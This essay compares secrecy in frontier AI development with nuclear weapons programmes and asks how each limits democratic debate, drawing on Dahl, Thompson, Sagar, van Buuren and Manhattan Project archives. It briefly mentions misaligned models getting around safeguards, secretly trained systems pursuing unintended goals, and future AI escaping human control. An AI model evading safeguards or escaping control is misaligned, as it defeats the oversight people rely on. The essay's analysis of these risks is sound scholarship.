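# Closed AI Development, Concentrated Expertise and Public Debate over Military and Governance Choices

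## How closed development can limit public debate

Closed development means building a technology inside organisations that withhold its methods, results or uses from outsiders for commercial or security reasons. Such organisations built the first nuclear weapons and now do most of the leading work in artificial intelligence (AI). This raises an old worry about democracy. If nearly everyone who understands a strategic technology works for a few organisations that share little of what they know, citizens and legislators may be unable to argue usefully about how to use it. They may have no way to tell a good option from a bad one, even though they can still vote and protest.

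Public deliberation here means argument among citizens and their representatives before a decision is settled, with enough information to judge the options. An independent expert is someone who can assess a technical claim and whose job, funding or security clearance does not depend on those making it. An engineer at an AI company is therefore not independent when assessing the company's own claims, even if the engineer is honest and knows more than anyone outside.

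### A state programme and a private industry

The United States built the first nuclear weapons as a wartime state programme, with help from Britain and Canada. The Manhattan Project, led from 1942 by General Leslie Groves of the Army, grew to nearly 130,000 workers and cost almost $2 billion, most of it for factories and the fissile material they made. A small committee supervised Groves, who had argued for three members instead of seven or nine because he could keep three people well informed. The public learned of the project when the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Within a week the government had released a technical history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. In 1946 Congress moved the work to a civilian commission but kept it inside the state. The law it passed gave rise to the "born secret" doctrine, under which nuclear weapons information is restricted from the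 moment it exists, whoever produces it. Other nuclear powers also ran state programmes. Van Buuren writes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that in all of them a few soldiers, scientists and officials make everyday policy without parliaments or courts intervening.

Private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and sell it to the public, businesses and governments. As research moved from universities into companies, the companies kept private much that academics would have published. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI and its backer Microsoft held its training data and processes closely, so outsiders could hardly examine the decisions behind it. Governments became involved largely as customers, and military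 officers do not direct the laboratories. In 2017, the US Department of Defense set up Maven, a project that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. By February 2026, the department was reporting 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI only encouraged developers to give the government 30 days' access before a model's release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

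Anyone can try a chatbot and form an opinion of it, which the public could not do with the atomic bomb. But the company and the state can both keep a military AI system secret, which makes it harder for the public to debate.

### Two kinds of secret

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people it has cleared. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets out the American rules. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, if it falls into a listed category, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that its release could do to national security. The categories include weapons systems and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems, so they cover the error rate of a targeting tool. Officials normally set classification to expire after ten years, or after up to 25 for more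 sensitive information, with exceptions for information such as the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. They may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassing an agency. Outsiders have trouble checking whether officials follow this rule because they cannot see the classified information.

A trade secret is information that a company may lawfully keep to itself. *§1839. Definitions* (United States Code, 2021) requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The definition has no expiry date, no counterpart to the rule against hiding errors, and no requirement that anyone describe how disclosure would harm the public. Competitors may lawfully reverse-engineer a product, but that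 helps little if the company never releases it.

Some of the most consequential AI is never released to the public. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems available only to the organisation that developed them, and predicts that the most advanced systems will be used there first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work in a laboratory, such as AI research or the evaluation of other models, even if customers can use the same model. This wider definition is more useful for questions about public knowledge, since a company can sell a model openly and disclose nothing about its own uses of it. Products generate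 user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from rivals. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use generates none of these. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

There are respectable reasons for both kinds of secrecy. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compares keeping model weights, the learned parameters of an AI system, from foreign adversaries with the wartime isolation of Los Alamos, and concludes that it would take unprecedented security. Charnock and colleagues add that details of a company's safeguards could help an adversary, or a misaligned model, get around them. They would give the public high-level summaries and send the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties, which would serve regulators well but voters less so. Secrecy can limit debate and still be justified,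 and people who favour what the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship, rule by a qualified minority, may not see that limit as much of a loss. Others would accept secrecy if there were second-order publicity, an open debate about what kinds of thing may stay secret and for how long.

### Four routes, and one invented vote

Suppose a legislature must vote on money for an AI system that picks out military vehicles in drone video. The defence ministry has classified the system's error rate, and the only people qualified to assess it work for the supplier. Debate could fail in four separate ways: the ministry withholds facts, few independent experts can interpret the facts that are public, the real decision comes before the public learns there was a choice, and the decision-makers hear mainly from insiders.

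If legislators know a military system's price and have the minister's word that it works, but don't know how often it mistakes a farm lorry for a missile launcher, they may end up debating only whether machines belong in war at all. Real purchases resemble this. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* criticizes the lack of even basic public information about what the Pentagon is adopting and how safe and effective it is. Showing that secrecy limited a debate, though, requires a fact that insiders had, that outsiders lacked, and that would have changed the argument. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because people can often judge a policy without the technical details. A voter does not need a warhead's blueprint to judge whether the country should own a thousand of them. Cases in which leaks, audits or published tests gave outsiders enough information would be evidence against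 the claim that secrecy limits debate. GAO's public count of 378 uses is a small example.

Suppose the ministry does publish the system's test results. In tests, it detected 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flagged 5% of civilian ones. At those rates, in a district with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, the system would correctly flag 95 military vehicles and wrongly flag 495 civilian ones, so about five of every six flagged vehicles would be civilian. Any statistician could do this calculation for the legislature. Judging whether the test footage resembled the district is harder, and no one outside the supplier can do it as well as the supplier's engineers.

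If outsiders misread public facts or left them unexamined, and watchdogs lacked the skills for their work, that would be evidence of too few independent experts. The Pentagon's office for operational testing is a close parallel. In 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though staffing later partly recovered. The office had 173 weapons programmes on its list. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that remaining staff told auditors they now had more programmes to oversee, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Even before the cuts, these testers were not independent under the strict definition, because the department whose weapons they assessed could abolish their jobs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and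 Prunkl, 2026) is evidence against a shortage, since over 100 AI experts contributed to it, with full discretion over what it said. Outsiders can also test some models when developers release open weights, the learned parameters that let others download and run a model. Neither the report nor open weights would let anyone examine the supplier's system in the example.

Even a well-informed public can have little influence if it votes after officials have committed to a system. By then, the ministry may have used the system in the field for a year, connected it to its command network and reassigned the analysts who used to watch the video. Rejecting the system would leave the ministry without either the system or the analysts. Dated records can show that officials committed themselves before they disclosed anything, and that reversal had become expensive by the time they did. A vote or consultation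 held while the options were still open would be evidence that timing had not limited the public's influence, as would a later reversal forced by the public.

An episode from 2026 shows the delay in public debate, though not every step by which closed development can cause it. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report prepared with AI falsely described a Chinese ship as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military began planning a response. The public learned of this in September from *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Within days, three senators were demanding investigations, according to *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026). In October, two senior House Democrats cited the near-miss, among other cases, in a letter asking the president for a closed-door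 briefing on the use of AI chatbots. They wrote that Americans had "a right to know", as quoted in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). The Pentagon had issued its strategy for faster AI adoption in January, so people could have objected to the general policy in time, but they didn't hear about this particular use of AI until months after it happened.

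The minister in the example takes advice from the ministry's programme office and the supplier, both of which want the sale to go through. Even honest advice can go wrong if no one in the room has ever had to explain a wrongly flagged lorry to its owner's family. Practitioners working with the Dutch defence ministry warned in War on the Rocks (2025) that governments which rely on industry for military AI risk inflated expectations, because reliable systems are much harder to build than the marketing suggests. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* also describes power passing from lawyers to engineers inside agencies. Minutes and invitation lists can show who advised whom, but a forecast that outsiders would have challenged if asked is stronger evidence that closed development narrowed the advice. Insiders often disagree among themselves, however, and if a minister hears the critics out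 and overrules them, closed development did not cause that decision, even if it was a bad one.

The routes reinforce each other, so addressing only one helps less than expected. If the ministry clears ten legislators to read the error rate, they still need someone to explain it, and if it funds an outside laboratory, the laboratory still needs access to the system. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, law professor Ashley Deeks describes a further difficulty: an AI system whose reasoning even its programmers cannot follow is now part of a classified process that Congress, with few staff and limited expertise, already struggles to oversee. Some of the missing facts may not exist, in which case even full disclosure would not provide them. When GAO asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor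 the system's outputs, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reported.

Public debate about a secret technology may also be poor because the subject is dull or difficult, as happens with many technical subjects on which every document is public. Secrecy can be blamed for a poor debate only if the debate would probably have been better without it.

### What can serve as evidence

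Six kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and each has a weakness. Researchers can use political theory to work out what a decision needs to be legitimate, but not to measure how often real decisions fall short. Nuclear archives are the best source on who knew what and when, but they open decades after the events, and van Buuren notes that some may stay sealed for good. The record is therefore skewed towards what governments were willing to release. It also concerns a different technology from AI.

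Counts of where AI experts work and audits of what developers publish are current and comparable across companies. But auditors can score only what they can see, and even a long document may omit an important fact. Press reports from 2026 describe particular decisions that counts don't capture. The account of the Chinese ship relies on unnamed sources, who may have had their own reasons for talking. Outsiders also can't tell how many similar reports went smoothly.

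Surveys measure what people know and prefer, and experiments can test whether information changes their minds. Both usually give people with no stake in the outcome a few minutes to make a simplified choice. The records of oversight bodies come closest to showing how a closed organisation is checked in practice, but overseers depend on what the organisation shows them. GAO's findings on the ten AI projects, for example, rest on what the department's own components told it.

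Newspaper coverage is a misleading sign of informed debate, because people can argue loudly about AI without knowing about the particular choices being made. Americans argued a great deal in 2026 about a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In a Vox article reposted by Sarkariforms, Joshua Keating observed that military partnerships with AI companies had become a highly charged subject, while the same firms' extensive work with the nuclear weapons complex drew less discussion. *The information space around military AI is being weaponized against us*, a newsletter essay from Weaponized Spaces, goes further, arguing that attention to one company's negotiations pushed congressional authorisation and oversight out of the discussion.

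A reader could have followed that dispute every day without forming a view on the questions in Stanford HAI's *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War*. Is a human meaningfully in control when a fighter pilot hands split-second targeting decisions to an autopilot? Should rules from a time when analysts could read only a small part of the intelligence they gathered still apply when software can sift as much as thousands of analysts? Asking whether people on either side could name the government's options and roughly describe the drawbacks of each is a better way to judge whether they are deliberating on these questions than measuring how much they argue.

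## Arguments from political theory

Asking whether voters can name the government's options assumes that voters should help choose among them. Many thoughtful people have doubted this, at least for a technology as difficult as the atomic bomb. Robert Dahl, a Yale political scientist and a leading theorist of democracy, disagreed with them but took their argument seriously, and he was still working on it more than thirty years after he first wrote about atomic energy.

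### Dahl's case against guardians

In *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953), Dahl concluded that democratic politics did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. He partly blamed secrecy, which had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more people than any old-fashioned dictator's had. But he thought complexity would have caused trouble anyway. Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) quotes his view that, "secrecy or no", atomic energy seemed to present choices "that defy wide popular understanding and control". Dahl allowed that rule by a small elite might be a healthy democracy's temporary adjustment to something new. He also pointed out that a fairly small number of people settle most policy in Western democracies. Falling short of an ideal of public debate therefore wouldn't set AI policy apart from other areas,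 such as tax policy.

One response to complexity is to let the people who understand the subject decide. Dahl found versions of this idea, guardianship, in Plato, in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party. He argued against it in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) and in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture based on the book for a university in Chile, then under military rule. He chose nuclear weapons as the strongest case for guardianship, because few subjects are as complex and none has larger consequences. He argued that to deserve their power, guardians would need to understand what is good for the public, know how to bring it about, and have the will, which he called virtue, to pursue it ahead of their own interests.

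Technical training does little to help people understand what is good. Nuclear policy depends on whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a country may threaten one to prevent it, when and against what targets it may use nuclear weapons, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small circle of nuclear planners was especially good at answering such questions, and he suspected that their work might even weaken their moral sense. He cited the strategist Paul Bracken, who knew of no analysis of how a nuclear war in Europe might be ended.

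Dahl thought that even the planners' technical knowledge was less help than it seemed. Specialists know one field well and necessarily know others badly. No science combines the technical and moral judgement that policy needs, and he suggested that anyone who thinks theirs does should state their policies in a dozen different fields and let experts in each one examine them. Much expert advice also rests on hunches about how the world works, and an outsider's hunches may be just as good. For example, American planners put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, though many critics had warned, from common sense, that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and by the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads.

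His most original argument is about risk. In one example, a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, and most people choose the certain one. When the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most choose the gamble. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this reversal as often among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones.

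Dahl then described a similar choice between nuclear strategies. One strategy offers a substantial chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if war comes, almost every American dies. Another offers a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. He denied that such a choice could have an expert answer. The same applies to the system that picks out military vehicles in drone video. Its engineers can tell a minister its error rate, but they can't use engineering to decide how many wrongly flagged lorries are acceptable for each real missile launcher found. The flu experiment removes a reason for preferring experts, but it gives no advantage to ordinary citizens, who contradict themselves just as readily.

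Dahl's argument about virtue relied on history. Authoritarian rulers all over the world had claimed to be guardians of the common good, and none had found a satisfactory way to select and train guardians, or to remove the bad ones. Their subordinates told them what they wanted to hear. Dahl conceded that democracies also make mistakes, but thought that a people who govern themselves can learn from them.

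Real nuclear and AI programmes differ from the guardianship this argument describes. Dahl's guardians rule without democratic control, and their subjects can recover power only by revolution. American nuclear planners answered to elected presidents, and AI engineers work for companies that must obey the law. Dahl knew the difference and argued, in a passage from the book quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, that people delegate authority only if they know enough to set safe terms for handing it over. Otherwise they have "alienated" it, and they live under guardians while still holding elections. A patient can leave an operation to a surgeon without knowing any surgery, because she can refuse it, ask another surgeon or sue if it goes wrong. On this view, citizens need to know enough about a targeting system to set conditions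 on its use and to withdraw their permission. That is a much lower standard than understanding how the system works, but a secret programme can still fail to meet it.

Dahl wanted democracies to govern their technical experts and to give citizens a larger part in decisions. Foreign Policy In Focus wrote that his ideas for participation looked like "so much tweaking". The best known, from his later *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), is a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for about a year, with specialists advising them, and then announce their choice. This is a reasonable way to handle complex issues, but it would work poorly for secret ones because a thousand randomly chosen people are unlikely to keep a secret for a year.

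### Thompson's dilemma and second-order publicity

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that citizens cannot judge some policies "because the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process" (quoted in Chinen, 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. If Congress had openly debated the programme's success, Japan would have changed its codes. Yet a government that never has to explain such a programme could use it badly, or illegally, for years. Democratic values support both secrecy and openness in such cases, because voters want officials to protect them and to explain how they do it.

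Thompson's answer was second-order publicity. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) sets out the version Thompson wrote with Amy Gutmann. A government may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and it must admit that it is hiding them. Citizens decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and review the details afterwards. A government that wanted secret prisons would have to win approval for having them, but it could keep any particular prison secret. Likewise, a legislature could decide in public whether a ministry may classify the error rates of targeting systems, for how long, and who outside the ministry must see them, without publishing the rates themselves.

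American practice has often fallen short of this. Thompson (2004), in *Democratic Secrecy*, reported that the government created more than 3.5 million new secrets a year and that until recently even the rules for classifying information had been secret.

Sagar doubts that better rules would be enough. Someone has to judge how much harm a disclosure would do, and that job falls to the executive, whose own conduct is in question. Explaining why something is secret may also give it away, which is why officials will neither confirm nor deny that some programmes exist. If citizens insist on reasons, they may get only vague ones. For half a century American officials refused to give even general information about the intelligence budget. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that a single figure would start a debate about why it had gone up or down, and that the debate would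 soon reach the agencies' activities. Congress later required the government to publish the total, which it has done every year since 2007. So argument about what may stay secret can succeed, though in this case it took decades.

Sagar argues that sharing the secrets with a committee of legislators or a court is of limited help, because citizens then have to trust people whose work they can't see either. A majority from the president's party may protect the president, and a hostile majority may use what it learns for its own ends. Disclosure after the event happens in public, but nobody can say in advance when a military secret will become harmless, and a later government may release only what embarrasses its rivals. Sagar concludes that democracies end up depending on leaks, and therefore on the judgement of the individuals who leak and the news organisations that publish.

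### Van Buuren on nuclear weapons

Thompson's answer requires a policy that citizens can discuss in general terms without wrecking it, and nuclear deterrence may not be one. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), separates the limits on democracy that come from the weapons themselves from those that come from the strategies states have chosen. The definition of democracy is procedural: what matters is whether citizens control a decision, however humane or cruel it is. They can do so in three ways:

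- In the representative mode, they elect and remove officials, and know enough to judge them.
- In the pluralist mode, parties, unions and campaign groups put pressure on the government, including between elections.
- In the participatory mode, citizens take part directly, for example through referendums and citizens' assemblies, or by doing or refusing the work that a policy needs.

Nuclear weapons fail Van Buuren's test even though it requires only that one of the three give citizens real power, and even though Van Buuren grants, for the sake of argument, that deterrence works and is worth its risks.

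In every nuclear-armed state on which researchers have information, the executive, usually one person, decides whether to use the weapons. Voters' representatives fund the arsenal when they pass the defence budget, but this does not mean they have agreed to its use. The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry calls this arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that the US constitution does not permit it. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) presents her case that "out of ratio" weapons, which let a few people injure vast numbers, are essentially ungovernable. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that power is concentrated because missiles arrive within minutes, leaving no time to assemble a parliament.

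Van Buuren finds that explanation weaker than it looks, because speed matters only for retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide on first use if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to consult a discreet group of legislators. Retaliation also wouldn't save a small country. According to a 1954 estimate, ten large thermonuclear bombs could effectively destroy the United Kingdom. The threat of retaliation may still deter an attack, but the retaliation doesn't have to be immediate. Missile submarines should survive a first strike, and India plans to retaliate after a delay.

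The remaining worry is that a strike on the capital would kill everyone entitled to give the order to retaliate. A state can prepare by letting military officers act in the leaders' place, and British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for this purpose. But that leaves the decision to unelected officers with secret orders. The paradox is that keeping the decision with an elected leader means making it before the missiles land, which is so soon that the leader decides alone. A state could avoid this by accepting slower and less certain retaliation, so van Buuren considers one-person control a result of strategy.

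**What voters can discuss.** Suppose most citizens want to keep nuclear weapons as a threat but never to fire them. If they say so in a referendum, the threat loses its force. They can't openly decide which attacks would warrant retaliation either, because an enemy who knows that a country would retaliate for the loss of a city but not of a naval base can treat the base as a safe target. Candidates who would never fire must sound exactly like those who would, so we can't infer from a vote for either whether the voter consents to nuclear war. Publicly debating the secrecy itself (second-order publicity) doesn't help, because a government that admits to hiding whether it is bluffing has already made its threat less believable.

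Some strategists think that having the weapons is enough to deter attack, whatever a government says about using them. A country that relied on this "existential" deterrence could debate its intentions openly. Van Buuren admits that its citizens would need something close to doublethink, since they would have to trust the threat to work while believing that nobody would carry it out. The main evidence for deterrence is wars that didn't happen, so nobody can be sure how much threat is enough, and this uncertainty pushes governments towards the more secretive strategy.

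Officials keep too much about nuclear programmes secret. They have respectable aims, such as stopping proliferation, protecting the arsenal and keeping threats credible, but they can't tell when they have done enough. India conceals even the cost of its nuclear energy programmes. American officials denied accidents and greatly understated the cost of the arsenal, and US nuclear documents take 57 years on average to reach the public. Van Buuren thinks governments could disclose costs, risks and history while keeping technical details secret, if they accepted a little less certainty.

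Some obstacles to democratic control of nuclear weapons remain under any strategy. A conventional war needs soldiers and factory workers, who can refuse to continue. A nuclear war needs very few people and could be over in minutes, before anyone can withdraw their consent. Using the weapons against another nuclear power could also destroy the voters, courts and parliament that would have held the leader to account. And the weapons threaten people everywhere, while only citizens of nine states could have any say over them. This last objection seems too broad, because by the same standard no single country could democratically decide its carbon emissions. The destruction of the electorate is a much stronger objection, because voters must survive a disastrous war to punish the government for it.

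### The case for secrecy

Van Buuren accepts that the case for nuclear secrecy is strong, and parts of it are even stronger for AI. A rival who steals a warhead design must still obtain fissile material and build the weapon, but a thief who copies a frontier model's weights has the finished model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall the copy. A company that publishes everything for the sake of democracy could arm people who aren't accountable to any electorate.

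Some findings are dangerous in themselves. For example, a way to break into widely used software helps attackers at once, while defenders still have to write and install a fix. The physicist Leo Szilard saw a similar danger before the atomic bomb existed, and urged his colleagues to keep their fission research private. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study by Katja Grace, who judged his success limited or ambiguous at best, but thought the effort had probably made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

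Officials also need to be able to debate candidly in private. When the British government refused to release the Cabinet minutes on military action in Iraq, its Attorney General argued that "ministers must have the confidence to challenge each other in private", as Universiteit Leiden's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026) records. Francis Fukuyama, in The American Interest's *The Limits of Transparency* (2015), argued that too much transparency undercuts deliberation, and questioned whether Congress had recently held many reasoned open debates. Chinen adds that the framers of democratic constitutions have needed secrecy, as have oppressed groups organising against their rulers. This evidence supports the view in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017) that a democracy can combine secrecy and transparency.

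The most democratic defence of secrecy appeals to delegation. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) starts from the common view that a democratic law binds people because of how their representatives made it, whether or not they agree with its content. If so, citizens can authorise a policy without knowing its details, provided officials stay within limits the citizens have set and can be held to account. The article distinguishes shallow secrets, which citizens know exist, from deep secrets, whose existence officials conceal. An order to leave a secret alone can bind citizens if the secret is shallow, but not if nobody has told them about the order. The Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI are at most shallow secrets, whereas a model that a company uses internally and has never mentioned is a deep one.

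Unlike the others, this argument treats secrecy as something that voters choose. But it assumes that the checks on secret policies work, and Sagar gives good reasons to doubt that. It also applies poorly to companies. Voters elect the legislators who pass trade secret law, so they have indirectly agreed that companies may have secrets. But they have not chosen a laboratory's directors or set limits on what those directors may hide when the technology matters to national defence.

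Secrecy can also make the insiders' own decisions worse. In the atomic programme, physicists and engineers learned only what their own jobs required. When international control came up for discussion, many of them lacked the data to judge whether inspections could succeed, as did the social scientists working on the question. Hatz reports that Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the failed postwar plans for international control, argued in 2021 that secrecy can severely damage deliberation within an organisation and weaken the trust that cooperation needs. If that is right, Fukuyama's defence of private discussion holds only where participants can share what they know, as Cabinet ministers usually can. It does not cover engineers who are forbidden to discuss their work with the next team.

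Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that training advanced AI in secret would be both unsafe and unethical. Only a few people could notice if a system was pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, and outside researchers who might have caught the mistake wouldn't know the system existed. Those few insiders would also hold a great deal of power over everyone else. His argument makes a much stronger case for disclosing that a system exists and how it behaves in tests than for publishing its weights.

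Secrecy may not even stop rivals from learning a laboratory's key ideas. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that a laboratory with security as good as Los Alamos would still leak such ideas. Competitors would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work. This weakens the case for secrecy, but secrecy would harm democracy just as much, because voters can still be kept from knowing what foreign spies have already learned.

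Chinen advises testing each claim that secrecy is needed. Protecting an intelligence source matters only as much as the intelligence the source supplies, and that intelligence matters only as much as it affects policy. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government justified war partly with classified information about weapons programmes and links to terrorists, and the claims turned out to be false. Officials who can keep their evidence secret leave citizens to suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Chinen would give the secrecy argument much less weight when officials can't answer hard questions about it, particularly when proposing a war.

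### What carries over to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital, hard to detect and built by private companies, that people disagree about its risks, and that it is developing fast and unpredictably.

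Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ. It supplies concepts, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, illustrates the last two uses. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead, but it also shows that governments once seriously considered giving up such a technology. The reply is persuasive, but it can't show how good the analogy is, because Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Someone who found nothing useful in that history would probably not be among the 43.

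For the question of public debate, five differences matter most.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main employer of the experts | States and their contractors | Private companies |
| Legal basis of secrecy | Classification, including the born secret doctrine in the United States | Trade secret law, with classification added for some government uses |
| Range of uses | War and deterrence | Almost any work done with information, including military work |
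| Rival developers | Nine nuclear-armed states | Several companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Ease of copying | Hard: a builder needs fissile material and large facilities | Easy once someone has the weights, though running them takes powerful chips |

Some of these differences help the public. People who use AI at work learn something about its mistakes, and rival companies have reasons to point out each other's. Others leave the public worse off. A legislature can question a general about a state programme, but it may need a new law before it can make a company answer. And because weights are easy to copy, developers have good reason to keep them secret, but they can extend that secrecy to matters where it isn't justified.

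Global reach is the only one of van Buuren's limits that inherently applies to frontier AI. Companies in a few countries make choices that affect people everywhere, and most of those people can't vote where the companies are based. The limit is weaker than it is for nuclear weapons, because a government can regulate a model's sale at home or refuse to buy it. It has no such control over another country's missiles or military AI.

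Most of the other limits are choices. Nothing about AI requires one official or chief executive to decide how a military uses it. AI also doesn't require secrecy about costs, accidents and error rates, even if there are good reasons to protect model weights and some technical details. Most uses don't require fast decisions either. Software may have to react to an incoming missile in seconds, but a ministry buying a system to search drone video has months to consult people. AI also lets militaries do without many of the people whose refusal could once have slowed a war. The ministry that reassigned its video analysts lost people who might have objected to what they were asked to do, but it could have kept some of them.

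The AI systems that governments now buy would not destroy the electorate, except perhaps where they help to control nuclear weapons. Some researchers think future AI could permanently escape human control. If they are right, this limit would apply to such systems by their nature, and voters would have to be heard before anyone built one.

The paradox of deterrence hardly applies to ordinary military AI, because a targeting system does not depend on bluffing and finds vehicles equally well whatever voters say about it. Publishing its exact weaknesses might help an enemy hide a missile launcher, but second-order publicity allows a government to keep those details secret. A legislature could announce that no targeting system may enter service until independent experts have checked its error rate, and the systems would work just as well. One possible exception is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction",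 a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that Hatz describes. Under it, states would deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. A government that adopted it might not be able to say openly which projects it would attack, or whether it was bluffing.

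## Archives: nuclear decisions taken by small groups

Theorists can explain why a nuclear programme might shut voters out, and historians can check whether one did by reading the memos, minutes and letters that governments have since released. In each of the American, British and French decisions below, a small group chose in secret. The cases differ in how much expert disagreement the group heard and how much the public could still change once it found out.

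### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945

The usual figure for the Manhattan Project's workforce, about 125,000, counts only people employed at its peak in June 1944. Many more worked on the project over time, because workers constantly quit or lost their jobs. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, construction crews turned over by about a fifth every month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's hiring records to estimate that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb before the war ended, or about one American in 250.

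Very few of the Manhattan Project's workers knew what they were making. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* quotes a 1945 guess from Life magazine that perhaps a thousand knew the work involved atoms, and that no more than a few dozen people in the country understood all of it. The figure of a thousand is probably too low, since Los Alamos alone employed a couple of thousand people and its scientists knew what they were designing. But even several thousand would be a tiny share of the workforce. The secret also leaked more than its reputation suggests. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that security officers opened over 1,500 leak investigations. The government had only just released the volume of the project's official history that records them, almost seventy years after the war.

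The Roosevelt administration first paid for the bomb with money that Congress had voted for other things, but by 1944 it needed far more. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and other officials briefed seven or eight congressional leaders and asked them to hide $800 million in a military spending bill. One senator learned of his meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was ordered not to tell his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never come across the word "fission" before. The money went into the bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who had asked about it. Congress had therefore legally approved the bomb, although nearly all its members thought they were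 voting for something else.

A few legislators noticed that a large project was under way. Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, wrote of "a growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress over the project's size and cost and the lack of official information. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who inspected military sites at his own expense, kept asking to see the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, until Roosevelt agreed to a visit. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee on wartime waste visit Hanford. The committee's chairman, Harry Truman, dropped his questions when Stimson asked him to. He then served almost three months as vice-president without learning what the project was for. Stimson told him after Roosevelt died in April 1945, less than four months before the first bomb fell.

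Stimson did consult experts about using the bomb. In May he set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, with a scientific panel of four physicists: Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer. All four held senior posts in the project, so none was independent of it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee concluded on June 1 that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton wanted more scientists to have a say. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that he briefed the staff of the project's Chicago laboratory the next day, and that seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply.

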